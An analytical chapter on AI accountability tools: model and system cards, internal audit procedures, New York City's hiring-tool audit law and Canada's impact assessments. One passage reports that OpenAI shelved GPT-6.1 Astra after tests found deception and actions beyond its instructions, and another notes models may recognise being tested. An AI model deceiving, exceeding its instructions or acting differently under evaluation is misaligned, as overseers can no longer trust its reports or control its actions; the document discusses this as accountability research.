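Ana could use this card. If she wants the van for a business, she can cite the card's exclusion of business loans. If she is under 30 and would repay, the model is more than twice as likely to score her below the cut-off as it is a man over 30 who would also repay. The vendor also admits that it never tested the model on people who, like her, have settled debts. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model could use its card to pursue remedies.

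The card doesn't contain Ana's own score, the debt record behind it or the cut-off her bank uses, which might be 650. All 40,000 loans in the test data went to people a bank had accepted, so the error rates may not hold for applicants whom banks turn away. The card also doesn't show whether anyone at the vendor thought 19% was too high, or could have stopped the release.

The entry on training data is thin because the template allows it. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that companies may keep training data confidential, and in that case asked for basic details such as the mix of groups in the data. One of their two sample cards describes a detector of abusive comments from Jigsaw, a Google company, whose training data are also proprietary. That card compares two versions of the detector. The first performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth treated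 them much more evenly. A card covering only the first version would have been badly out of date by the fifth, so developers need to update the card with every release.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged the main weakness of model cards, which is that a card is only as accurate as its author is honest. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommended outside audits as well.

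### From model cards to system cards

A loan-scoring model does one task, so its developer can count how often it fails. A general-purpose model can write code, answer medical questions and operate a computer, and its behaviour depends partly on the filters, instructions and tools in the product around it. Developers of general-purpose models therefore began to publish system cards, which are much longer than model cards. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, from March 2023, was about 60 pages long and described what outside testers had got the model to do before OpenAI added its safeguards.

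OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a risk report published on 1 September 2026, shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra, is an example of what developers now document. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The report covers the evidence for this, the safeguards the level requires, resistance to misuse, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) and the consequences for users. No section is about whether the model works worse for some groups of people, which the original model card was mainly meant to show.

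Such a report is also harder to check. The other sample card in Mitchell and colleagues' paper describes a smile detector tested on a public collection of celebrity photographs, so anyone with the model could repeat the test. Few people could repeat a test of whether Astra can break into a well-defended network, and OpenAI has good reasons not to publish instructions.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three methods: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that each has limits. For instance, a model may recognise that it is being tested, and good results may then not carry over to ordinary use. An outsider who reads only the results is unlikely to notice this.

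### An internal audit, stage by stage

Documents help more if somebody has the job of reading them before release. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, set out a procedure for a company's own staff to audit its systems. They described the process approvingly as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". Internal auditors can object before a product has harmed anyone.

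Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an imaginary consultancy that has two clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

The first stage is *scoping*. The product team hands over its plans and a statement of the ethical principles it has to follow. The auditors then write a review of the intended use and an assessment of its social impact. An internal ethics board, which should include a range of viewpoints, examines the project and records its opinion.

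In *mapping*, the auditors find out who built which part. They list the people involved, diagram the system and interview the engineers. They also start a "failure modes and effects analysis", a technique from safety engineering that lists foreseeable ways a product could fail. A false alarm from the child-abuse tool could split up a family, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. The photo booth could fail customers who have autism or come from cultures where people smile less in photographs.

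*Artifact collection* means gathering the documents that the product team should already have, including datasheets and model cards. The auditors work from a checklist, and if a document is missing, they may write it themselves or make the team write it afterwards. The datasheet for the photo booth's training pictures shows that 77.8% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under, so the auditors know to test the booth on older faces.

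During *testing*, the auditors try to make the system fail. They might give the child-abuse tool invented profiles of different families to see whether it has learned to associate abuse with race or poverty. They then rate each risk as high, medium or low according to its likelihood and severity.

In the last stage, *reflection*, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree with the engineers on a plan to reduce the risks. They collect everything in a "design history file", an idea borrowed from medical devices, and write a summary report. The consultancy might approve the photo booth after retraining it on more varied faces and adding a screen that asks customers for permission. It might delay or drop the child-abuse tool.

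The procedure assigns an author to nearly every document, but it does not require anyone to sign off a stage before the next begins. The audit team and the company's leaders can review the final plan when deciding whether to release the product, but the leaders can still release one that the auditors consider unsafe. Raji and colleagues also do not define what counts as passing. For example, they give no figure for how close the error rates for different groups must be.

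Raji and colleagues acknowledge the conflict of interest in auditing one's own employer, and warn that an audit can turn into reputation management. Two of them, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, later came into conflict with their own employer, Google, where they led the ethical AI team. Gebru left in December 2020 after managers objected to a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later for what it called breaches of its code of conduct.

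### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Internal review can stop an important product. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report that it had shelved the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

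GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The tests had therefore found a fault in its main selling point, since people who leave a model to work alone cannot easily notice when it exceeds its instructions. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

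This was a real consequence, and presumably an expensive one, but it is less clear whom OpenAI was accountable to. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a safety committee of the board oversees the decisions. The committee has some power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed.

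A committee that can question managers and delay their product meets Bovens's definition of a forum. But this committee is part of OpenAI, and it applies standards that OpenAI writes and can change quickly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that in August 2026 the company described its original framework, written largely in December 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously.

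On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI also proposed stricter documentation. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a type of training by trial and reward. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks, and is used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate safeguards for research, use by its own staff and public release, with a required review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

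A safety case is more useful to a reviewer than a model card because it must include an argument for a conclusion, which the reviewer can reject. A model card can list results without interpreting them. In nuclear power the reviewer of a safety case is normally a regulator, whereas OpenAI runs its own reviews.

Outsiders have gained some access. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, which make it considerably more independent than an audit by employees. However, it is still a pilot, OpenAI invited the assessors, and Bogen's question of who controls the scope and publication still applies.

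The law has a limited role here. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Its risk procedures apply to released models and, in some cases, to models in internal use that might evade oversight, so they would mostly not cover a model that was never released.

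OpenAI was therefore accountable mainly to itself for GPT-6.1 Astra. The press made the decision public and obtained a short explanation. If the company's leaders had decided that the model was good enough, they could have released it without any outsider's approval.

### How complete the documents are

Developers have adopted the templates widely. The papers on datasheets and model cards each have more than 2,000 citations, according to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025), and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, has built model cards into its service. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined about 32,000 cards there and found that they had a moderate effect on how often people download a model, so developers have some incentive to write them.

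The sections a critic would need, on limitations and evaluation, are the ones developers leave least complete, as Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) note in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, a study of the US government's public list of its AI systems. Researchers have blamed weak incentives, a lack of time and money, and bad faith. If the vendor of the loan model had left the last section of its card blank, Ana would not have learned that the vendor never tested the model on people with settled debts. Even a complete card may not be written for her. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) relays the concern that the format suits engineers and regulators better than the people a model affects.

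For the largest developers, the best evidence is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere check how much companies disclose about their main models. Each company gets a score out of 100, one point for each item, on subjects such as training data, risk reduction and economic impact. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition, gives these averages:

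| Edition | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| 2023 | 37 |
| 2024 | 58 |
| 2025 | 41 |

The fall in scores in 2025 was probably less severe than it looks. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several items stricter that year and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. The earlier rise is easier to trust because the eight companies that took part in both 2023 and 2024 gained 19 points on average. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. Stricter scoring may not explain all of a drop that large.

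The spread between companies is more informative than the trend. Stanford University (2025) describes three clusters of companies: the best, led by IBM, scored around 75, a middle group around 35 and the worst around 15. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, were in the middle group. The researchers suggest that these five have a reason to avoid a bad score but little reason to aim for a good one. Companies in the same market can differ by 60 points, which suggests that disclosure is largely a matter of choice. The index measures only disclosure, so a company could gain points by candidly describing poor practice.

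### What record-keeping does to the work

More complete records would not necessarily be more truthful. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) argue that a duty to keep records changes the work being recorded. They build on Philip Agre's 1993 account of how organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. Somebody divides the work into units that a computer can store, managers get staff to work in those units, and the staff learn what the computer counts and adjust to it. Chappidi and colleagues cite employers who monitor office attendance through door cards. Some employees began "coffee badging", or swiping in and leaving soon afterwards, and Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours.

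Researchers surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems to find out how often record-keeping changes organisations. In 87% of cases, the organisation automatically recorded information about its system. Fifty-eight respondents said record-keeping had changed the organisation, and 50 of them thought the changes were positive. Some described colleagues becoming more careful, but 23 said employees had resisted record-keeping or tried to evade it. One had seen staff alter data in bulk to meet their performance targets and change it back after the audit.

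The respondents came from an online recruitment platform, most had five years' experience or less, and they were describing their own employers, so the percentages are rough. Still, the effect can occur without anyone cheating. Suppose Ana's bank makes its clerks write a justification whenever they overrule the score, but not when they accept it. Busy clerks will overrule it less often, so the bank's records will show that experienced staff rarely disagree with the model. An auditor may take this as evidence that the model is good.

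The most common reason for keeping these records, which 74% of respondents gave, was to monitor or improve the system's performance. Only 11% said that an outside organisation had ever queried or challenged them.

### Records and the right to demand them

No forum can judge a complaint without records. An ombudsman who reopens Ana's case has to know what data the model received about her debt and whether a clerk looked at the result. If nobody recorded this at the time, no legal power will recover it. However, critics fear that documentation takes the place of accountability, because a company can respond to a complaint by pointing to a long system card and a thick audit file.

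The reply is correct, but it is a better argument for logs than for model cards. Chappidi and colleagues distinguish records *about* a system, such as test results and specifications, from records *from* it, which show what it did. Model cards, system cards and most of an internal audit file are records about a system. They could help the ombudsman decide whether the bank should have been using the model. To find out what went wrong with Ana's application, the ombudsman would need the bank's logs, which are records from the system.

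It also matters who can demand to see the records. American law requires medical device manufacturers to keep a design history file, on which Raji and colleagues modeled theirs. The contents are similar, but government inspectors can demand to see the manufacturer's file. The EU's AI Act requires comparable technical documentation for high-risk AI systems. Where no such law applies, a vendor can complete all five stages of the audit, find that its model mishandles settled debts, and keep the file to itself.

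## New York City's law on auditing hiring tools

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) requires employers that screen job applicants with certain kinds of software to have an outside auditor test the software for bias every year, and to publish a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

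The outsiders who audited face recognition and COMPAS had no agreed standard to apply and no power over the companies. New York's city council specified what auditors must measure, required employers to pay for the audit, and gave a city agency the power to fine them. But few employers have published an audit, and the agency has found almost no violations.

### Which tools count

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a "simplified output", such as a score, ranking or recommendation, about job applicants or candidates for promotion. It applies at every stage of screening, so an employer needs an audit even if its tool only picks whom to interview. The job must have some connection to an office in the city. The law does not cover a tool that searches a bank of résumés for people to invite to apply, because those people have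 not applied yet.

The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The council left that phrase undefined. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, supplied a definition after two rounds of public comment. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool meets the test if the employer does any of the following:

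- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion that it reached in another way, including by human judgement

Suppose a hotel choosing receptionists gives a software score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and references 25%. That hotel needs an audit. A second hotel that uses the same software but gives the score 33%, the interview 34% and references 33% doesn't need one, although the score could still decide a close contest. Applicants can't see these weights, and, as Wright and colleagues point out, the same person could encounter the same product at two employers and have the protection of an audit at only one.

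### What an employer has to do

The employer must hire an independent auditor, who cannot have helped make, sell or use the tool and cannot work for, or have a financial interest in, the employer or the vendor. The city does not license or approve auditors. The audit must be less than a year old whenever the employer uses the tool.

The law places no duties on vendors. New York can regulate employers that hire there, but not software companies based elsewhere, so employers are responsible for products they usually did not build. A vendor often arranges one audit for many customers, using data pooled from all of them. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The pool can include employers that were hiring for different kinds of jobs.

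The employer must then post a summary on the careers pages of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the results for each group and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also disclose when it began using the tool.

Employers must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice must name the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses and explain how to request a different selection process. The employer can refuse the request unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it to agree. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), one general notice on the employer's website is enough for all its jobs. Once that notice has been up for ten business days, the employer can use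 the tool to screen applicants on the same day it advertises a new job.

The law allows a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. The Rules of the City of New York set the usual amounts at $375 for the first, $1,350 for the second and $1,500 after that. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days could owe

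$375 + $1,350 + 28 × $1,500 = $43,725

Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, though they find it unclear whether the city should count violations by system, by applicant or by job advertisement.

The department handles complaints about missing audits and notices, and refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. The law doesn't give rejected applicants a new right to sue, but they keep any rights they already had.

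### Selection rates and impact ratios

The *selection rate* is the share of a group's applicants whom a tool selects. The *impact ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the rates are 50% and 45%, and

women's impact ratio = 45% ÷ 50% = 0.9

American employers often check such ratios against the *four-fifths rule*. Under this rule of thumb, federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method has an adverse impact on a group. The rule is not the legal test for discrimination, and an employer with a ratio above 0.8 can still lose a lawsuit.

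Local Law 144 uses the same arithmetic but sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool gives women a ratio of 0.3 complies with the law if it publishes that number and gives the required notices. The employer does not have to stop using the tool or improve it, although it may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

For tools that score applicants without selecting any, auditors calculate each group's *scoring rate*, the share of the group that scores above the median for the whole sample. They divide this by the rate of the highest-scoring group to get the impact ratio. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) object that employers rarely use the median as their cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take an online test, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of those are men,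 16% of men and 4% of women get an interview. The ratio at the employer's cut-off is 0.25, which the published audit would not show.

Auditors must calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The department's worked example, in which an invented tool scores applicants for "culture fit", shows why the combinations are useful. The women's ratio is 0.82, just above four-fifths, but only 3 of the 12 Asian women score above the median, and their ratio is 0.33. Ratios for such small groups are also unstable, since one more of the 12 scoring above the median would raise that figure to 0.44. Auditors may therefore leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some flukes, but reports often have no ratios for Native American or Pacific Islander applicants as a result.

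A bigger problem is that many applicants do not state their sex or race, and the city does not let auditors infer it. If the tool that advanced 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women also rejected 40 applicants whose sex nobody recorded, the true ratio depends on how many of those 40 were men and how many were women.

| The 40 unrecorded applicants | Men advanced | Women advanced | Lower impact ratio |
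| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left out of the calculation | 50 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.90 (women) |
| Half men, half women | 50 of 120 | 45 of 120 | 0.90 (women) |
| All women | 50 of 100 | 45 of 140 | 0.64 (women) |
| All men | 50 of 140 | 45 of 100 | 0.79 (men) |

The employer would publish 0.9 in all these cases, with a note that the calculation leaves out 40 people. If 28 or more of the 40 were women, the true ratio would be below 0.8.

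Even with complete records, an impact ratio only compares how often candidates from each group advance. It doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. An employer could meet the four-fifths rule and still fail another reasonable standard of fairness, just as COMPAS met one standard and failed another.

### Searching for the audits

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for employers' audits as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates.

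| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Eighteen employers had posted an audit, but some had posted the same report as their software vendor, which left 13 distinct reports. Later accounts of the study sometimes give 13 as the number of audits found. Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice.

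Students often ran out of time after clicking through 17 or more pages. Some employers put the documents in a page footer or a list of frequently asked questions, among privacy policies and diversity statements. One posted an audit under a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not the kind the law covers.

The study can't show how many of the roughly 95% of employers without a published audit were breaking the law. Some may not use such a tool, or may have decided that theirs falls outside the definition. Others may still be looking for an auditor, may never have heard of the law, or may have an unfavourable audit that they prefer not to publish. Missing notices are even weaker evidence, because employers can send them by email and the students did not apply for any jobs. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers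 that comply but can't tell which of the others are in breach.

When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. All 23 may have been right, but checking would require knowing how much weight their managers gave to a hiring tool's score, and employers can describe that however they like.

The published results also looked suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study by Lara Groves and colleagues, people in the audit industry said many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, though it may have stopped using the tool.

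Wright and colleagues say they cannot prove that employers were hiding bad results, but employers have an obvious incentive to do so. Publishing a poor ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, while withholding it risks a modest fine if the enforcing agency finds out. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes, which reduces one of the risks of publishing, but applicants can still sue.

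### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues, a team from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit.

These included audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because some of that software only stores applications and some of the companies may not hire in New York. It still suggests that the law reaches only a small part of automated hiring.

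In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and in several the people with missing data far outnumbered the rest. To find out how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the lowest possible selection rate for each group:

lowest selection rate = selected members ÷ (known members + all unrecorded applicants)

The same calculation turned 45 of 100 women into 45 of 140 above. On this assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The assumption is deliberately extreme, since the missing applicants can't all belong to every group at once. When the researchers assumed instead that the missing applicants were distributed like the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, but people who decline to state their race may well differ from people who state it.

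Even as published, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This does not necessarily contradict the nine out of 386 in the earlier study, because a full audit contains 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and fourteen for combinations), and one low ratio puts the audit in the 53%. The later sample was also much larger. The low ratios appeared only when auditors divided applicants by race, or by race and sex together, and not when they compared men with women overall.

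The source of the data was another weakness. When there are too few records of a tool's actual use for a statistically significant audit, the department allows auditors to use "test data", meaning any other data. It requires only an explanation of where the test data came from. About 16% of the reports used test data. In one case, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and in another, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate, so neither audit could have revealed how the tool treats real people.

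Three-quarters of the reports used real records, but readers often could not tell whose. Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had each posted reports with apparently identical results for tools from HireVue, which sells interview and assessment software. The rules on pooling may well permit this, but someone who applies to JetBlue wants to know what happens to JetBlue's applicants, and JetBlue may set a different cut-off from Citizens.

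Auditors and vendors sometimes drew conclusions that their data could not support. One auditor said tools had "passed" even where most applicants' demographic data were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm gave a failing result. One vendor said its audit had ensured that no bias of any kind influenced its screening, but its public report did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group.

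### How the city enforced the law

Vilda Vera Mayuga, the department's commissioner at the time, told the council that her staff were not experts in AI or discrimination and that the city had given them no new resources for the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She described an "education-first approach" and said the department had not received many complaints.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective".

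The state's auditors had tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's general helpline. Three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits and conducted the HireVue audits with the apparently identical results.

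The department asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool. An applicant whose employer has illegally failed to send a notice is unlikely to know either, so the low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying.

The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way employers had posted the results. The city's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the review could not have caught employers that used a tool without publishing an audit.

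The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints, check that employers renew their audits every year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the software in its investigations. But it would not study why so few people complained, set up a way to look for violations without a complaint, or commit to investigating all the potential violations the state had found.

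### What changed in 2026

In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, took office and appointed Samuel Levine to run the department. Levine had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer regulator, and had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. His appointment was a good test of whether the law had been failing because the city lacked the will to enforce it.

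His early priorities included hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, the subjects of executive orders described in Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). In February, the department also acted for job seekers by inspecting employment agencies and sending compliance notices to more than 270 of them. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP Takes Action to Protect Job Seekers* (2026) describes this as part of "Fee Free February", a campaign against predatory agencies, not as a check on their software.

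By autumn the department was paying more attention to AI. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine set out a strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, and spoke at a council hearing on AI in October. In November the law firm WilmerHale told its clients to expect tougher enforcement. Its *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. The proposed rules it lists concern hidden fees and AI chatbots.

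Little seems to have changed for Local Law 144 itself. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection does not appear to have announced a fine or a lawsuit under it in 2026. In August, the department's public page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still offered the 2023 rule and guidance and still stated that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023. New York City Council's *Local Law 25*, passed in 2026, requires a study of how algorithmic tools, including automated hiring tools, affect employees.

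The department may have sent warnings or opened investigations without publicising them, and outsiders would not be able to see some of the improvements it promised. But an employer deciding whether to pay for an audit can only consider the cases it hears about.

The city has a similar problem with its own software. In August 2026, City & State (2026) reported on another audit by State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, which examined how New York City governs its agencies' use of AI. Among other things, the audit criticized the city for relying on agencies to report which tools they use. The city responded that its annual list, published in March, had documented a record number of tools. A longer list is useful, but it doesn't reveal any tools that an agency has left out. A year earlier, DiNapoli had found that the state government also lacked an effective framework for governing its agencies'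 AI.

### Can the law be repaired?

There is a strong case that the law has failed. It was meant to reduce discrimination in hiring, but nobody can tell whether it has, because nobody knows which employers use the tools or what the unpublished audits contain. It was also meant to help applicants make informed choices, but the students could hardly find the reports, and an applicant who did find one would need to know what an impact ratio is. Even then, the applicant could not compare the tool with the human reviewer they might get instead, because nobody has to audit human reviewers.

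People who want to fix the law reply that most of these faults come from specific design choices. The most damaging was to make coverage depend on how an employer uses a tool. Wright and colleagues would cover any system that uses applicants' data to score or rank them, however much weight the employer claims to give the result. Both hotels would then need an audit. The three tests are in the department's rule, not the council's law, so the department could probably broaden them without new legislation. It would meet resistance, because industry lobbying shaped the current definition, according to research cited by Gerchick and colleagues.

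A compulsory register would help almost as much. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers file each audit with the city before they use a tool, and that the city keep every version online. Some employers now replace last year's audit with the new one at the same web address. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. With a register and a clear definition, an employer that used an unlisted tool would plainly be breaking the law. The researchers also want auditors to show how much the missing data could change each ratio, to test scores at the cut-offs employers actually use, and to cover other characteristics, such as age and disability.

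It is harder to know what to do about bad results. A legal minimum for the impact ratio would give audits consequences, but it would also encourage auditors and their clients to choose data that produced a passing figure. Protecting employers from lawsuits over the ratios they publish would make them more willing to publish, but it would hurt applicants who might have sued. A register should come before either change, because an employer can easily avoid a minimum if it can decide that it doesn't need an audit.

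The sources disagree about whether the city already has the power to look for violations on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues read the law as relying on complaints and giving the department no such power. The Comptroller concluded that proactive enforcement is allowed but rare. The Comptroller's reading seems better, because the law lets the city's lawyers bring any court action appropriate to correct a violation, and its text does not require a complaint first. The department could start by writing to large employers that advertise jobs in the city to ask which tools they use.

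There is some evidence that the law has had an effect even without much enforcement. One employer told the Cornell researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for its New York jobs to comply. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to do good by making employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. But an employer that stops using its software goes back to human judgement, which may be more biased than the software or less.

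The law has failed so far mainly because employers decide whether it applies to them and almost nobody checks. Advocates of repairing the law are right that both faults can be corrected, but they have less reason to be confident that the city will act. The department turned down the Comptroller's request to look for violations proactively, and it has not publicly reversed that decision, even under a commissioner who has more money and staff and favors enforcement.

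Even a repaired law would do little for an individual applicant. A woman the software rejected could learn that it advances 45% of women and 50% of men, but not why it rejected her, and no one would have to look at her application again.

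## Canada's impact assessments and public registers

Canada's federal departments have less room to opt out than New York employers do. Before using software to help make decisions about people, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire about the harm the software could do, and publish the result. The score determines which safeguards the department must provide, but the department answers the questions itself.

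### Where the idea came from

Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, proposed impact assessments for American public agencies, modelled on the environmental reviews governments carry out before building a road or a dam. An agency would examine a system before buying it, disclose it, take public comments, and then allow a "due process challenge period" in which people could contest how it had handled the assessment. The agency would later repeat the process. According to the Institute for the Future of Work's summary of the proposal, also titled *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the aim was to help communities decide where, or whether, such systems are acceptable.

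Canadian officials had begun drafting their own rules in October 2017, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Like the American proposal, the rules they launched in March 2019 call for self-assessments that are published and repeated. The Canadian rules have no comment period and give the public no way to block a system.

### Whom the directive binds

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets the rules. The Treasury Board is a committee of ministers that manages the federal administration, and the secretariat is its staff. The directive covers "any system, tool, or statistical model" that a department uses to make an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client. An administrative decision is one that an official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests.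 The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples that include assessing benefit claims, deciding who may enter the country, and opening an investigation into someone's conduct. Foreigners abroad and federal employees have the same protection as Canadian residents.

A system counts even if it only assists an official, so coverage does not turn on weights as it does in New York.

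The directive does not cover systems that a department is still testing. It also excludes officers who report to Parliament, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. State-owned corporations can adopt it by agreement. A private bank like Ana's does not have to complete an assessment.

A department completes the questionnaire when it starts designing a system and again before launch, to check that the answers match what it built. It then publishes the second version on the government's open-data website in English and French. It must review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. It must also publish any required expert review, or a summary of it, and information on how well the system meets its objectives. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that 2023 amendments extended the directive to the government's internal services and required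 departments to publish the assessment and the review's findings before launch. The Treasury Board amended the directive again in June 2025, and existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026).

### How the score works

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the measures a department takes to reduce that risk. In 2024 it had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, lists the points available in each area.

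| Area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project | Reasons for automating, groups it serves | 10 | 22 |
| System | Capabilities, who built it, who is in charge | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The decision it makes or supports | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income, and how reversible they are | 20 | 52 |
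| Data | Personal information, security, bias and accuracy | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | Whom the department consulted, and what they said | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation | Data quality, fair procedure, privacy | 37 | 67 |
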